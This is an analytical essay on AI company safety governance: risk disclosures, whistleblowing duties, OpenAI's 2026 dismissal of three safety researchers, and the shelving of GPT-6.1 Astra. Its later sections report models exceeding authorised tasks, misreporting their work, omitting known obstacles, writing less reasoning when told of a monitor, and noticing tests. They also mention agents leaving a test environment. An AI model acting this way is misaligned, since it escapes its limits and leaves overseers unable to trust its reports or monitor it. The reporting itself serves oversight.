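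Anthropic's promise is in its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates a company. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 version committed the company to developing AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* quotes the current purpose, which is "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". Almost any decision short of recklessness could pass as responsible under that wording, so it offers little guidance on whether Anthropic should delay a given model.

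The prospectus is more specific, though it consists of admissions and contains few promises about safety. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company share the concern. It also warned that a badly aligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it, because models write a growing share of the company's code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, highlighted the company's warning that capabilities might grow faster than its ability to develop and apply safety measures. Anthropic added that models may work too fast for human reviewers to follow.

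The State of AI, a small news site, argues that a stock-offering filing such as Anthropic's S-1 deserves more weight than an executive's essay, because the company can be liable for what it tells prospective investors. But lawyers list remote dangers as well as likely ones, since leaving one out can bring a lawsuit. Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 of 335 pages and also cover such things as losing key staff, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company had played the danger down by mentioning existential risk briefly and in the passive voice. The filing is good evidence that Anthropic's management considers catastrophe possible enough to disclose, but it gives no probability.

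Amodei has been more willing to give numbers. Nolan reports Amodei's estimate of the chance that AI will destroy humanity as between 10% and 25%, but according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, the 25% figure also covered severe misuse and the destabilising of society.

A promise normally creates a duty to the person who receives it. Employees can complain about a broken promise more easily than "humanity", which did not negotiate with OpenAI. Coxon chose Anthropic for its reputation on safety, and others presumably turned down better offers for the same reason. A company that recruits people by promising to put safety first owes them at least an honest account of when it has not.

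A company has a duty not to endanger strangers, even if it has promised nothing. If promises were the only source of duty, Meta and xAI would owe less than OpenAI simply because they had promised less, and every company would learn to avoid making promises. A promise adds a further duty, such as providing the computing power or holding the review that the company announced.

### Nobody outside to say no

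Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics in its early years, feared that after the restructuring there would "no longer be anybody really" who could tell the company that a rushed decision was wrong. An old idea in political philosophy helps explain why this matters. A person who lives at the mercy of a kind master is still not free, because the master could change his mind and nobody could stop him. People exposed to AI risk are in a similar position when a company decides for itself how much danger is acceptable, even if it decides well.

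Opponents of regulation can point out that customers already avoid unsafe products, courts award damages, and insurers charge careless firms more. These checks work fairly well for harms that leave people alive to sue, but they work badly for a disaster too large to insure and come too late if nobody survives.

Good self-governance cannot fully answer this complaint, because a company that investigates every warning well is still the judge in its own case. Where no outside check exists, the company therefore has a duty to help create one by letting in evaluators who can publish what they find, reporting to officials, and not lobbying against every law that would give those officials power. Once a competent regulator exists, the company's duty is instead to obey it and tell it the truth.

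### What an employee needs before she goes public

Theories of whistleblowing address the same questions from the employee's side. Richard De George, an American business ethicist, published the best-known account in 1981, in an article about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. He was reluctant to demand heroism from Ford's engineers, and his conditions for whistleblowing reflect that.

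De George argues that an employee may go public if her company will do serious harm, she has told her immediate superior, and, after getting no effective response, she has tried the remaining channels inside the firm, up to the board. She is obliged to go public only if she also has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to think that speaking out will bring about the necessary change and is worth the risk to her.

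His demand for documents suits the Pinto case, where Ford had crash tests, drawings and cost estimates that an engineer could have photocopied. It also suits a skipped safety test at an AI company. But a forecast that superintelligence will kill everyone within ten years concerns a system that does not exist yet. The forecaster can produce graphs of rising capabilities, logs of models misbehaving in smaller ways, and a chain of reasoning from these to human extinction. Reasonable, impartial observers have looked at such evidence and disagreed. Documents that would convince all of them might become available only after a system had escaped control, when disclosure would be of little use.

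De George's requirement to exhaust internal channels also fits this case poorly. He had in mind managers who did not know of a danger or would not admit it. An Anthropic researcher who took her concern to the chief executive in September 2026 would have found that he largely agreed with her. It is hard to say when someone has exhausted internal procedures if the company accepts her premise and carries on.

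On De George's account, then, most staff who forecast catastrophe were entitled to speak but not obliged to. Michael Davis, another American philosopher, thought this sort of theory started in the wrong place. In "Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing" (1996), he pointed out that whistleblowers often prevent nothing, and that much of what they reveal is wrong without being physically harmful. He suggested that their duty comes from complicity. An employee must reveal what she has learned through her work if she belongs to the organisation voluntarily, believes that it is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing, and believes that her own work will contribute to the wrong if she stays silent. Both beliefs must also be justified and true.

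Under Davis's theory, if it is wrong to expose billions of people to a serious risk without their consent, that wrong is happening now and would remain a wrong even if everyone survived. Coxon therefore does not have to prove that a catastrophe is coming. She also does not have to expect success, which few employees acting alone could do. The theory applies more strongly to a pretraining researcher like her than to a colleague in payroll, because someone who trains the largest models contributes directly.

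Davis's requirement that the belief be true raises the same difficulty. Hubinger shares Coxon's fears but thinks Anthropic is trying its best. Anthropic's staff disagree about whether a company that is trying its best in a dangerous race commits a serious wrong. An employee can meet De George's requirement by finding a document, but no document can settle whether Davis's theory applies to her.

Both accounts place a heavy burden on one employee, which a company can lighten. If she has to use internal channels before she goes to the press, the company owes her channels that reach someone who can act on her warning. If she needs documents, it should not keep her from records relevant to her concern. And if it asks her to do work she reasonably believes is wrong, it owes her its reasons and a way to decline the task without losing her job.

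### From hearing a warning to stopping the work

A duty that takes the company an afternoon to fulfil needs much weaker support than one that requires it to give up a model. The table lists these duties from least to most demanding.

| Duty | Grounds that support it best | What should trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Hear the warning | Only insiders can know | Any sincere concern |
| Investigate | The company now knows; only insiders can know | A claim that someone can check |
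| Answer | Promises to staff and the public | A completed inquiry, or a refusal to hold one |
| Not punish | Only insiders can know; promises | An honest warning, even a mistaken one |
| Tell the authorities | No outside check; only insiders can know | A credible danger to people outside the company |
| Slow or stop | The basic duty not to endanger others, together with knowledge | Strong evidence, or the failure of a safeguard the company relies on |

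A company hears a warning when someone with the power to act on it reads it. This takes so little effort that even a company that thinks its safety staff are cranks has no good reason to refuse.

Executives may object that many warnings are guesses. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei cautions against "doomerism", meaning treating doom as inevitable and thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. A company cannot investigate a feeling of dread, but it can ask the worried employee what she has seen, which result would reassure her, and whether anyone has run that test. AI companies usually give some weight to guesses in their own planning. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power based on forecasts of demand, although, as Mills notes, it admits that it has misjudged its needs before. A company that leases data centres on uncertain forecasts has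 good reason to spend a week investigating an uncertain warning.

A company's answer has to address what the employee said. After Coxon resigned, Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its scaling policy. All of this could be true and still not address his complaint that people who understood the danger had decided to go ahead anyway. A better model is a longer Anthropic document that assesses how far the company's own systems pose catastrophic risk in several categories. It sets out the company's evidence on capabilities and safeguards, so critics can dispute the reasoning, although Anthropic has redacted at least one appendix.

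Protection from punishment has to cover people who turn out to be wrong. Suppose that one warning in twenty reveals a real danger. If a company punishes employees for the other nineteen, it will soon stop hearing about the real dangers too, because employees cannot be sure in advance that their warnings are correct. The protection does not cover someone who invents evidence, or who publishes the design of a model when a report to a regulator would have been enough. But it does little if the company can call any awkward disclosure a breach of trust.

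Telling the authorities can hurt a company even when it has behaved well, since officials may leak the information and competitors may gain. The case for telling them is still strong when the danger extends to outsiders who cannot protect themselves from something they have not heard of. Hugging Face spent days investigating an attack by an unknown party while OpenAI had information about the agents in its systems. OpenAI should have given warning sooner, whether or not it believed that AI could cause human extinction.

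### The duty to slow down

Slowing or stopping is the obligation that needs the strongest justification and attracts the strongest objections. The board of an ordinary Delaware company must act in the company's best interests, but this has never entitled it to injure third parties for profit, even if directors say they owe it to their shareholders to go on. A director whose factory poisons a river, for example, cannot excuse it by pointing to the dividend. Anthropic's directors have even more freedom because it is a public benefit corporation, which means they must weigh investors' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. CNA reports that the law protects them if they make an informed and disinterested decision that considers all three. On safety questions, OpenAI's board may consider only the company's mission.

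The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, so such decisions should not surprise them. But the law does not require Anthropic to make those decisions. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the stock, or $2 million worth of it, may sue the board for neglecting the public benefit. Mowshowitz reads the same prospectus as saying that automated AI research is the core of Anthropic's plan, that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it, and that it will pace its work only if the rest of the industry does too.

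The benefits that people lose by waiting are a more serious matter. About 0.9% of Americans die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, for instance by curing diseases. About 0.09% of the population would then die because of a year's delay. If the company and its rivals spent that year on safety research and cut the risk of extinction over the following decade from 10% to 9%, they would lower each person's risk of death by one percentage point, about eleven times the risk added by waiting. But if the staff forecast is a thousand times too high, the same proportional improvement lowers the risk by only 0.001 percentage points, and waiting loses 90 times as many lives as it can be expected to save.

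The numbers are invented, apart from the death rate, and they count only people alive now. Anyone who cares about later generations will accept a much longer delay. Still, the numbers show how two decent people can read the same warning and disagree about a pause. Someone who discounts the forecasts heavily has a respectable reason to oppose a year's delay. The discounted risk is still well above the nuclear goal, but that goal doesn't include what people might gain. The same person has no such reason to oppose two more weeks of testing after a safeguard has failed, or to skip the inquiry into why it failed.

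A forecast alone, however sincere, rarely obliges a single company to stop. The duty is much firmer when the forecast comes with a confirmed report that the monitor does not work, that the agents have left the test environment, or that the company has reached a point where its own published policy requires it to halt.

Some people think a private company has no authority to decide such questions. They argue that elected governments settle how much danger a country will accept, and that a few executives in San Francisco have no mandate to withhold a technology voters may want. The US government has acted on a similar view. Anthropic refused to let it use the company's models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's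 technology, and the Department of War then designated the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

The fact that nobody elected these executives is a stronger argument against going ahead than against holding back. A company needs authority to expose eight billion people to a risk, and those people have given it none. It needs no permission to leave a model untrained, just as a drug company needs none to abandon a drug. Referring the matter to the government is not a complete answer while the president calls the companies' concerns "a hoax", as Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. Executives who believe the public should decide can still give officials and voters the information to do so, beginning with the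 incident logs, the test results and the objections of their own staff.

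## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who wanted the company to give outsiders more access and to keep its models' reasoning readable. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say this was a pretext and that they were fired for their safety work. Depending on whose account is right, OpenAI either punished people for honest warnings or enforced a rule that any firm with valuable secrets needs.

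Korbak, Wang and Balesni had all been close to the events of that summer, as they explained a week later in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had joined OpenAI to work on monitorability and had investigated why its Astra models were harder to monitor. He was also the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni, a founding member of the evaluation group Apollo Research, tested models for misalignment and took part in the same investigation. Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute. At OpenAI she helped run the work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and she coined the term "pacing", which the July statement made popular. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed that statement.

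All three had been open about their opinions. Zvi Mowshowitz collected posts in which Balesni, while still at OpenAI, put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%, and Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy to be allowed to say so.

### From a leaked story to three dismissals

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report from late October, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. During the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid designs in which a model reasons for longer but writes down fewer of its steps. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel with about two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal.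 He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt.

Greenblatt was by then also helping METR read the logs of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. There was already tension inside the company over how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president in charge of research and safety, wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property hidden, while Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access.

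On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. They found that some of those chats deleted messages automatically. About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October.

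Each of them left with a different explanation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, that it gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that a security guard took his badge. Balesni was told he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked company secrets.

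OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She replies that the company had given her access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it almost a year earlier. The department did not, and the two inboxes appeared as one on her phone. She says that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September, she told the executive within minutes.

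### The letter and OpenAI's reply

The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other internal oversight bodies, and posted it publicly on 8 October. They denied being The Information's source and pointed out that the story had damaged their own attempt to get companies to agree on limits. They also denied having dealt with outsiders in any way their jobs did not allow. They then made three recommendations:

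1. OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, and should not use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from it.
2. It should preserve the monitorability of its most capable models, and should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further while safety depends on it.
3. It should go on supporting open discussion between its safety researchers and people outside the company.

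Under the last of these they asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI agreed with almost all of it. The day before, a research leader had told staff in a memo, which the company later gave to NPR, that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the recommendations (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). In a statement on 9 October, the company said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It added that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith (full statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

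OpenAI has not said what the further breach was. It told NPR that each of the three had violated policy more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company described a pattern of misconduct and did not connect the dismissals with METR. This account is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says OpenAI told him, unless the company gave him only part of the reason.

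| Point | Where it stands by the end of October |
|---|---|
| OpenAI fired all three on the same day after an internal investigation | Agreed |
| Some of their Signal chats with Greenblatt deleted messages automatically | Agreed, though Korbak calls this ordinary security practice |
| Wang could still open an executive's email | Agreed, and OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem |
| The three broke clear policies on sensitive information | Disputed |
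| OpenAI fired them for their safety advocacy | Disputed |
| What information they mishandled, and what the further breach of trust was | Undisclosed |
| Who gave The Information its story | Unknown; the three researchers and Greenblatt all deny it |

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman to ask what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns. The letter set a deadline of 13 November, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI was free to ignore it, as it had been with the lawmakers' letters of 2024.

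### Why outsiders cannot settle the case

Employers usually have decent reasons for not saying why they dismissed someone. An explanation can ruin the person's career, and in a leak case it can confirm the secret. Other people may also be involved, such as the executive whose email Wang opened. But this practice mainly protects the employee, and Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three of them directly, which it could have done without telling the public anything.

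A second difficulty is that OpenAI decides what counts as sensitive. If it sued a former employee for stealing a trade secret, a judge would examine whether the information was one, but it can fire someone on its own judgment. The letter says that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was still writing its policies while the work went on. If so, even a careful employee might not have known what was allowed.

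Korbak's job made the limit even harder to find, because he was supposed to give an outside investigator information about OpenAI's agents. The fact that he wrote to Greenblatt therefore does not show that he exceeded his duties. To establish that, someone would have to compare his messages with what OpenAI had authorized him to say, and some of those messages no longer exist. The missing messages might have supported OpenAI's case or cleared him.

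OpenAI has a better case than many of its critics allow. Its model designs are among its most valuable assets. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR, but it too makes an exception for model architectures. A security team looking for a leak will be suspicious of disappearing messages, whatever they contained. Other employees, such as Julie Steele, had kept their jobs after criticising the industry in public, so speaking out was evidently not enough by itself to get someone fired.

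The researchers' case rests mostly on how OpenAI handled the dismissals. Wiblin takes the three different reasons as a sign of a pretext. I find that argument weak, because three people can break the same policy in different ways. I find it more troubling that OpenAI publicly accused the researchers of something worse than what they had described, when they say it had never explained to them in writing what they had mishandled. An honest employer might do this on a lawyer's advice, but it would also suit an employer that had no good reason to dismiss them.

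Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) give the sharpest version of the critics' view in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, arguing that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. Koch runs a service for AI whistleblowers and Turner had resigned from Google DeepMind, so neither is neutral. Their argument also assumes that OpenAI fired the researchers for talking to evaluators, which OpenAI denies.

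The explanation may lie between the two official versions. The researchers may have broken a rule that many colleagues also broke, and OpenAI may have enforced it against them because they were a nuisance. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Balesni said he partly hoped it was only a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep after a hard summer. Knowing how OpenAI treated other staff who used disappearing messages with outsiders would help in choosing between these explanations, and the company could find that out fairly easily.

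OpenAI kept METR as one of the four outside assessors it announced in November, which partly addressed one of the researchers' fears. The terms allowed less access than Altman had promised in September, but nobody can say whether they would have allowed more had Korbak stayed.

### Two earlier dismissals

OpenAI had faced similar accusations before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on its Superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, nobody outside the company knew at the time what they had allegedly leaked.

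Aschenbrenner gave his version two months later, in an interview that Mowshowitz discussed in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. After a security incident, he sent it to some board members, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning for doing so. Before his dismissal, a company lawyer questioned him about his views on AI and his loyalty. He said the leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after checking it for anything sensitive. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company told him it would have given him a warning instead of firing him if not for the memo.

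OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security. Outsiders cannot settle this dispute either, but they can argue about a specific document, because Aschenbrenner knew which one OpenAI objected to and could explain why he thought it harmless. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's openness about its objection made the company look worse, and suggests that the experience may have affected how it handled the 2026 dismissals. If so, OpenAI learned from Aschenbrenner's case to explain less to its staff.

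In the other case, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led its product policy team, in January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported a month later that she had opposed a planned "adult mode", which would have let ChatGPT produce erotic material, and had doubted that the company could keep it away from teenagers. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The company also said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

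Her objection concerned harm to children and users, not human extinction, but the dispute followed the same pattern. An employee who disagreed with a product decision lost her job on a ground that outsiders could not check, and the company denied that the two were connected. OpenAI may be telling the truth every time. A company with thousands of employees will sometimes have to dismiss someone who has also raised concerns, and critics should not be immune from dismissal. But a denial without evidence is less persuasive the third time, because the company would issue it whether or not it was true.

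### Where an internal report goes

On paper, staff at these companies have safer ways to raise a concern than talking to an outside researcher. Reports to OpenAI's anonymous Integrity Line go to its compliance team. Under the version of Anthropic's scaling policy adopted in October 2024, anonymous reports go to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees that policy. A report about that officer's own conduct can go to a member of the board. Google DeepMind had not published its policy as of January 2026. Google promises in its general code of conduct not to retaliate against people who report a possible breach of the code, company policy or the law, but that would not obviously protect someone who reports a worrying test result that breaks no rule.

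The first person to read a warning, then, usually works for management. According to the House Democrats' letter, which relied on The New York Times, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, the warning reached people who could have acted on it, and anonymity would have made no difference.

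A formal investigation can have a similar weakness. In early 2024 outside lawyers examined Altman's conduct after the board's failed attempt to remove him. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give the lawyers relevant information.

These policies also protect people who make reports, but much of what Korbak and Balesni did was ordinary work. They circulated a proposal, argued about METR's access and talked to an outside researcher. An employee who does such things may not consider them whistleblowing, and may learn only when she loses her job that the company does not either.

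None of the three companies is known to publish how many safety reports it receives or what happens to them. Research on ordinary corporate misconduct suggests that a large number is a good sign, though the companies might be afraid it would look bad. In "Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems" (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 American public companies. Firms whose staff used the system more went on to have fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. This is only a correlation, and well-run firms may have both more trusting employees and fewer scandals. Even so, it would be a bad sign if a frontier company's safety hotline received no calls in 2026.

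### What colleagues learn from a dismissal

Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. The claim is second-hand and comes from an interested party, but earlier research makes it plausible.

Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees in several industries for "An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence" (2003). Of these, 85% had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Asked why, 30% said they feared being seen as a troublemaker or complainer, 25% thought speaking up would change nothing, and 22.5% feared retaliation. The sample is small, and most of the issues were less serious than a dangerous AI system. Still, the results suggest that protecting employees from dismissal would solve only part of the problem, because those who expect to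 be heard politely and then ignored also have a reason to keep quiet.

James Detert and Amy Edmondson interviewed nearly 200 people at all levels of one large technology company for "Why Employees Are Afraid to Speak" (2007). About half said they did not feel safe speaking up. Although the company had an ombudsman and a grievance procedure, employees passed around stories about people who had said the wrong thing and then suddenly disappeared from the firm. Few knew the details, but the stories still discouraged them from speaking up.

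Neither study compared a company before and after a dismissal, so neither can show how many warnings the October dismissals deterred at OpenAI. But the second helps explain why an unexplained firing may do more damage than an explained one. If OpenAI had announced that it dismissed an employee for emailing a model's design to a rival, her colleagues would know what to avoid. When the offence is secret, any employee who talks to outsiders can worry that they have committed it too.

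The sums at stake make people cautious even when the odds seem low. Suppose a researcher holds $2 million in shares that have not yet vested, and thinks that raising a concern carries a 1% chance of losing her job. The expected cost to her is $20,000. If three colleagues vanish one afternoon and her estimate rises to 5%, the cost becomes $100,000, although the danger she wanted to report is the same as before. (These figures are invented.)

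### What a fair procedure would need

American employers can generally dismiss a worker without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is not illegal. Many union contracts require just cause, and an outside arbitrator can decide whether the employer had it. In a 1966 case, the arbitrator Carroll Daugherty set out seven questions for deciding this, including whether the worker had fair warning of the rule, whether the employer investigated fairly and found substantial evidence, and whether it treated other workers the same way. OpenAI may have good answers to all seven questions for its three researchers, but it has not published any and, by the researchers' account, did not give them any.

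The easiest improvement would be to give a dismissed researcher written reasons. A private letter could name the rule, the conduct and the date without exposing the researcher or the confidential information. She could then answer the charge, and the company could not quietly replace it with another one later. The letter would become evidence in a lawsuit, which might worry OpenAI's general counsel, but an employer that is sure of its reasons should be able to accept that.

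Someone who does not report to the executives involved should also review the case. The reviewer could check server logs to see how often Wang opened the executive's email, read the permissions Balesni says he received, and find out whether colleagues who did the same things kept their jobs. The public would need only a short finding on whether safety advocacy played a part. A committee of directors could appoint the reviewer, but a reviewer chosen jointly with the employee would be more convincing. A company that fears another leak can suspend an employee's access at once and keep paying her during the review.

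Clear rules on talking to evaluators might have prevented the dispute. Anthropic's approach is simpler, since its staff may share information with METR unless it falls into a listed category. By contrast, under OpenAI's arrangements from November, if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

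The confirmation rule has some merit, because it keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of a published report, and Apollo may state that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The approved list is harder to defend, because assessors are unlikely to ask for an employee whose concern they have never heard of, even though OpenAI says they can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Wang worried that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". A better rule would let any employee speak to an assessor in private, and would give her a written list of the technical details she must leave out and a named person to ask when she is unsure.

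## OpenAI's shelved model and the company rules behind such decisions

On 28 September 2026, three days before it fired the three safety researchers, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Worried staff often ask their employers to withhold a model. OpenAI did so based on its own tests, and no regulator is known to have asked it to.

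### Why OpenAI held one model back and released another

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, named two faults in the model: it did not reliably stay within the work a user had authorised, and it did not always tell users accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the first fault includes going beyond a task without checking back for instructions. The model had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. This improvement may be connected to the faults, since a more persistent model has more chances to go past a limit.

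Jain told The Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* noted that The Wall Street Journal did not name the evaluations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far the model fell short or exactly what standard OpenAI had set. It is also unclear from the press accounts whether Jain's team, Sam Altman or the board made the final decision.

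OpenAI gave up the launch a day before its annual developer conference, while it was struggling to catch up with Anthropic among business customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*. The decision must have hurt OpenAI's business, but not for long. In mid-November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, two to seven weeks after customers would have received the shelved model.

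The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, had some of the same trouble. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reviews its system card, the document in which a company publishes a model's safety results. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. The fault in GPT-6.2 Astra may well have been milder, but without scores for both models on the same tests, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model had improved enough or the company had relaxed its standard. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, which makes its good scores less reassuring.

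GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, had a different weakness. OpenAI's tests showed a "substantial decrease" in how much people could learn from its written reasoning. In one test, telling the model that a monitor was present could make it write much less, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. In its *Safety Overview* of the model, OpenAI replied that it had seen evasion largely when testers told the model to evade. It added that Astra was less likely overall to violate safety and security restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

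This is a reasonable defence, because a well-behaved model needs less watching. But less informative reasoning also weakens the evidence that the model behaves well. OpenAI held back a model that behaved worse than its predecessor but released one that was harder to check, which was the problem Korbak and his colleagues had mainly warned about.

### How OpenAI decides

The 2025 version of OpenAI's main safety framework, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes, and OpenAI must have safeguards while developing it. METR's *Common Elements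 of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies contain capability thresholds, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to GPT-6 Astra, for the model's cybersecurity capabilities. *Path to Astra* explained that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could still release the model once it had stronger protections, and two days later the company judged that it had them.

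OpenAI staff test a model, and the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior employees, judges whether it has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Executives decide after receiving the panel's advice. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board oversees them and can order a delay. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had held up other models by asking for more data. He said nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that had tried to block OpenAI's restructuring, found this encouraging but pointed out that the public does not know when or why the committee used its power.

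OpenAI's published thresholds do not obviously cover what went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra. The thresholds concern what a model can do, but Astra misreported its work and exceeded its instructions, which are faults in how it behaves. OpenAI therefore seems to have applied a stricter standard than its thresholds required. That is to its credit, but outsiders cannot hold a company to an unpublished standard, and they would not notice if the company lowered it. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI has since described a safety-case process that requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, even though this slows releases.

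### How OpenAI rewrites its rules

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework stayed in force. Not For Private Gain called the new document a watered-down version of the old one. The Preparedness Framework committed OpenAI to stop further development of a model that reached Critical capability and to work with outside testers. The new document does not commit OpenAI to stop, and it provides only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts. OpenAI has designated the new document as its framework under SB 53, so it is the one the company can be penalized for violating.

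OpenAI says the new framework covers what the law requires, while the old one describes practices that can go further. Any careful lawyer might have advised the same. When a law lets companies write their own rules and a regulator can fine them for breaking those rules, they have good reason to put only a few modest promises in the enforceable document.

OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the new framework. It presents material changes to the board committee "for oversight" and publishes the reasons within 30 days, but the procedure does not require the committee to vote.

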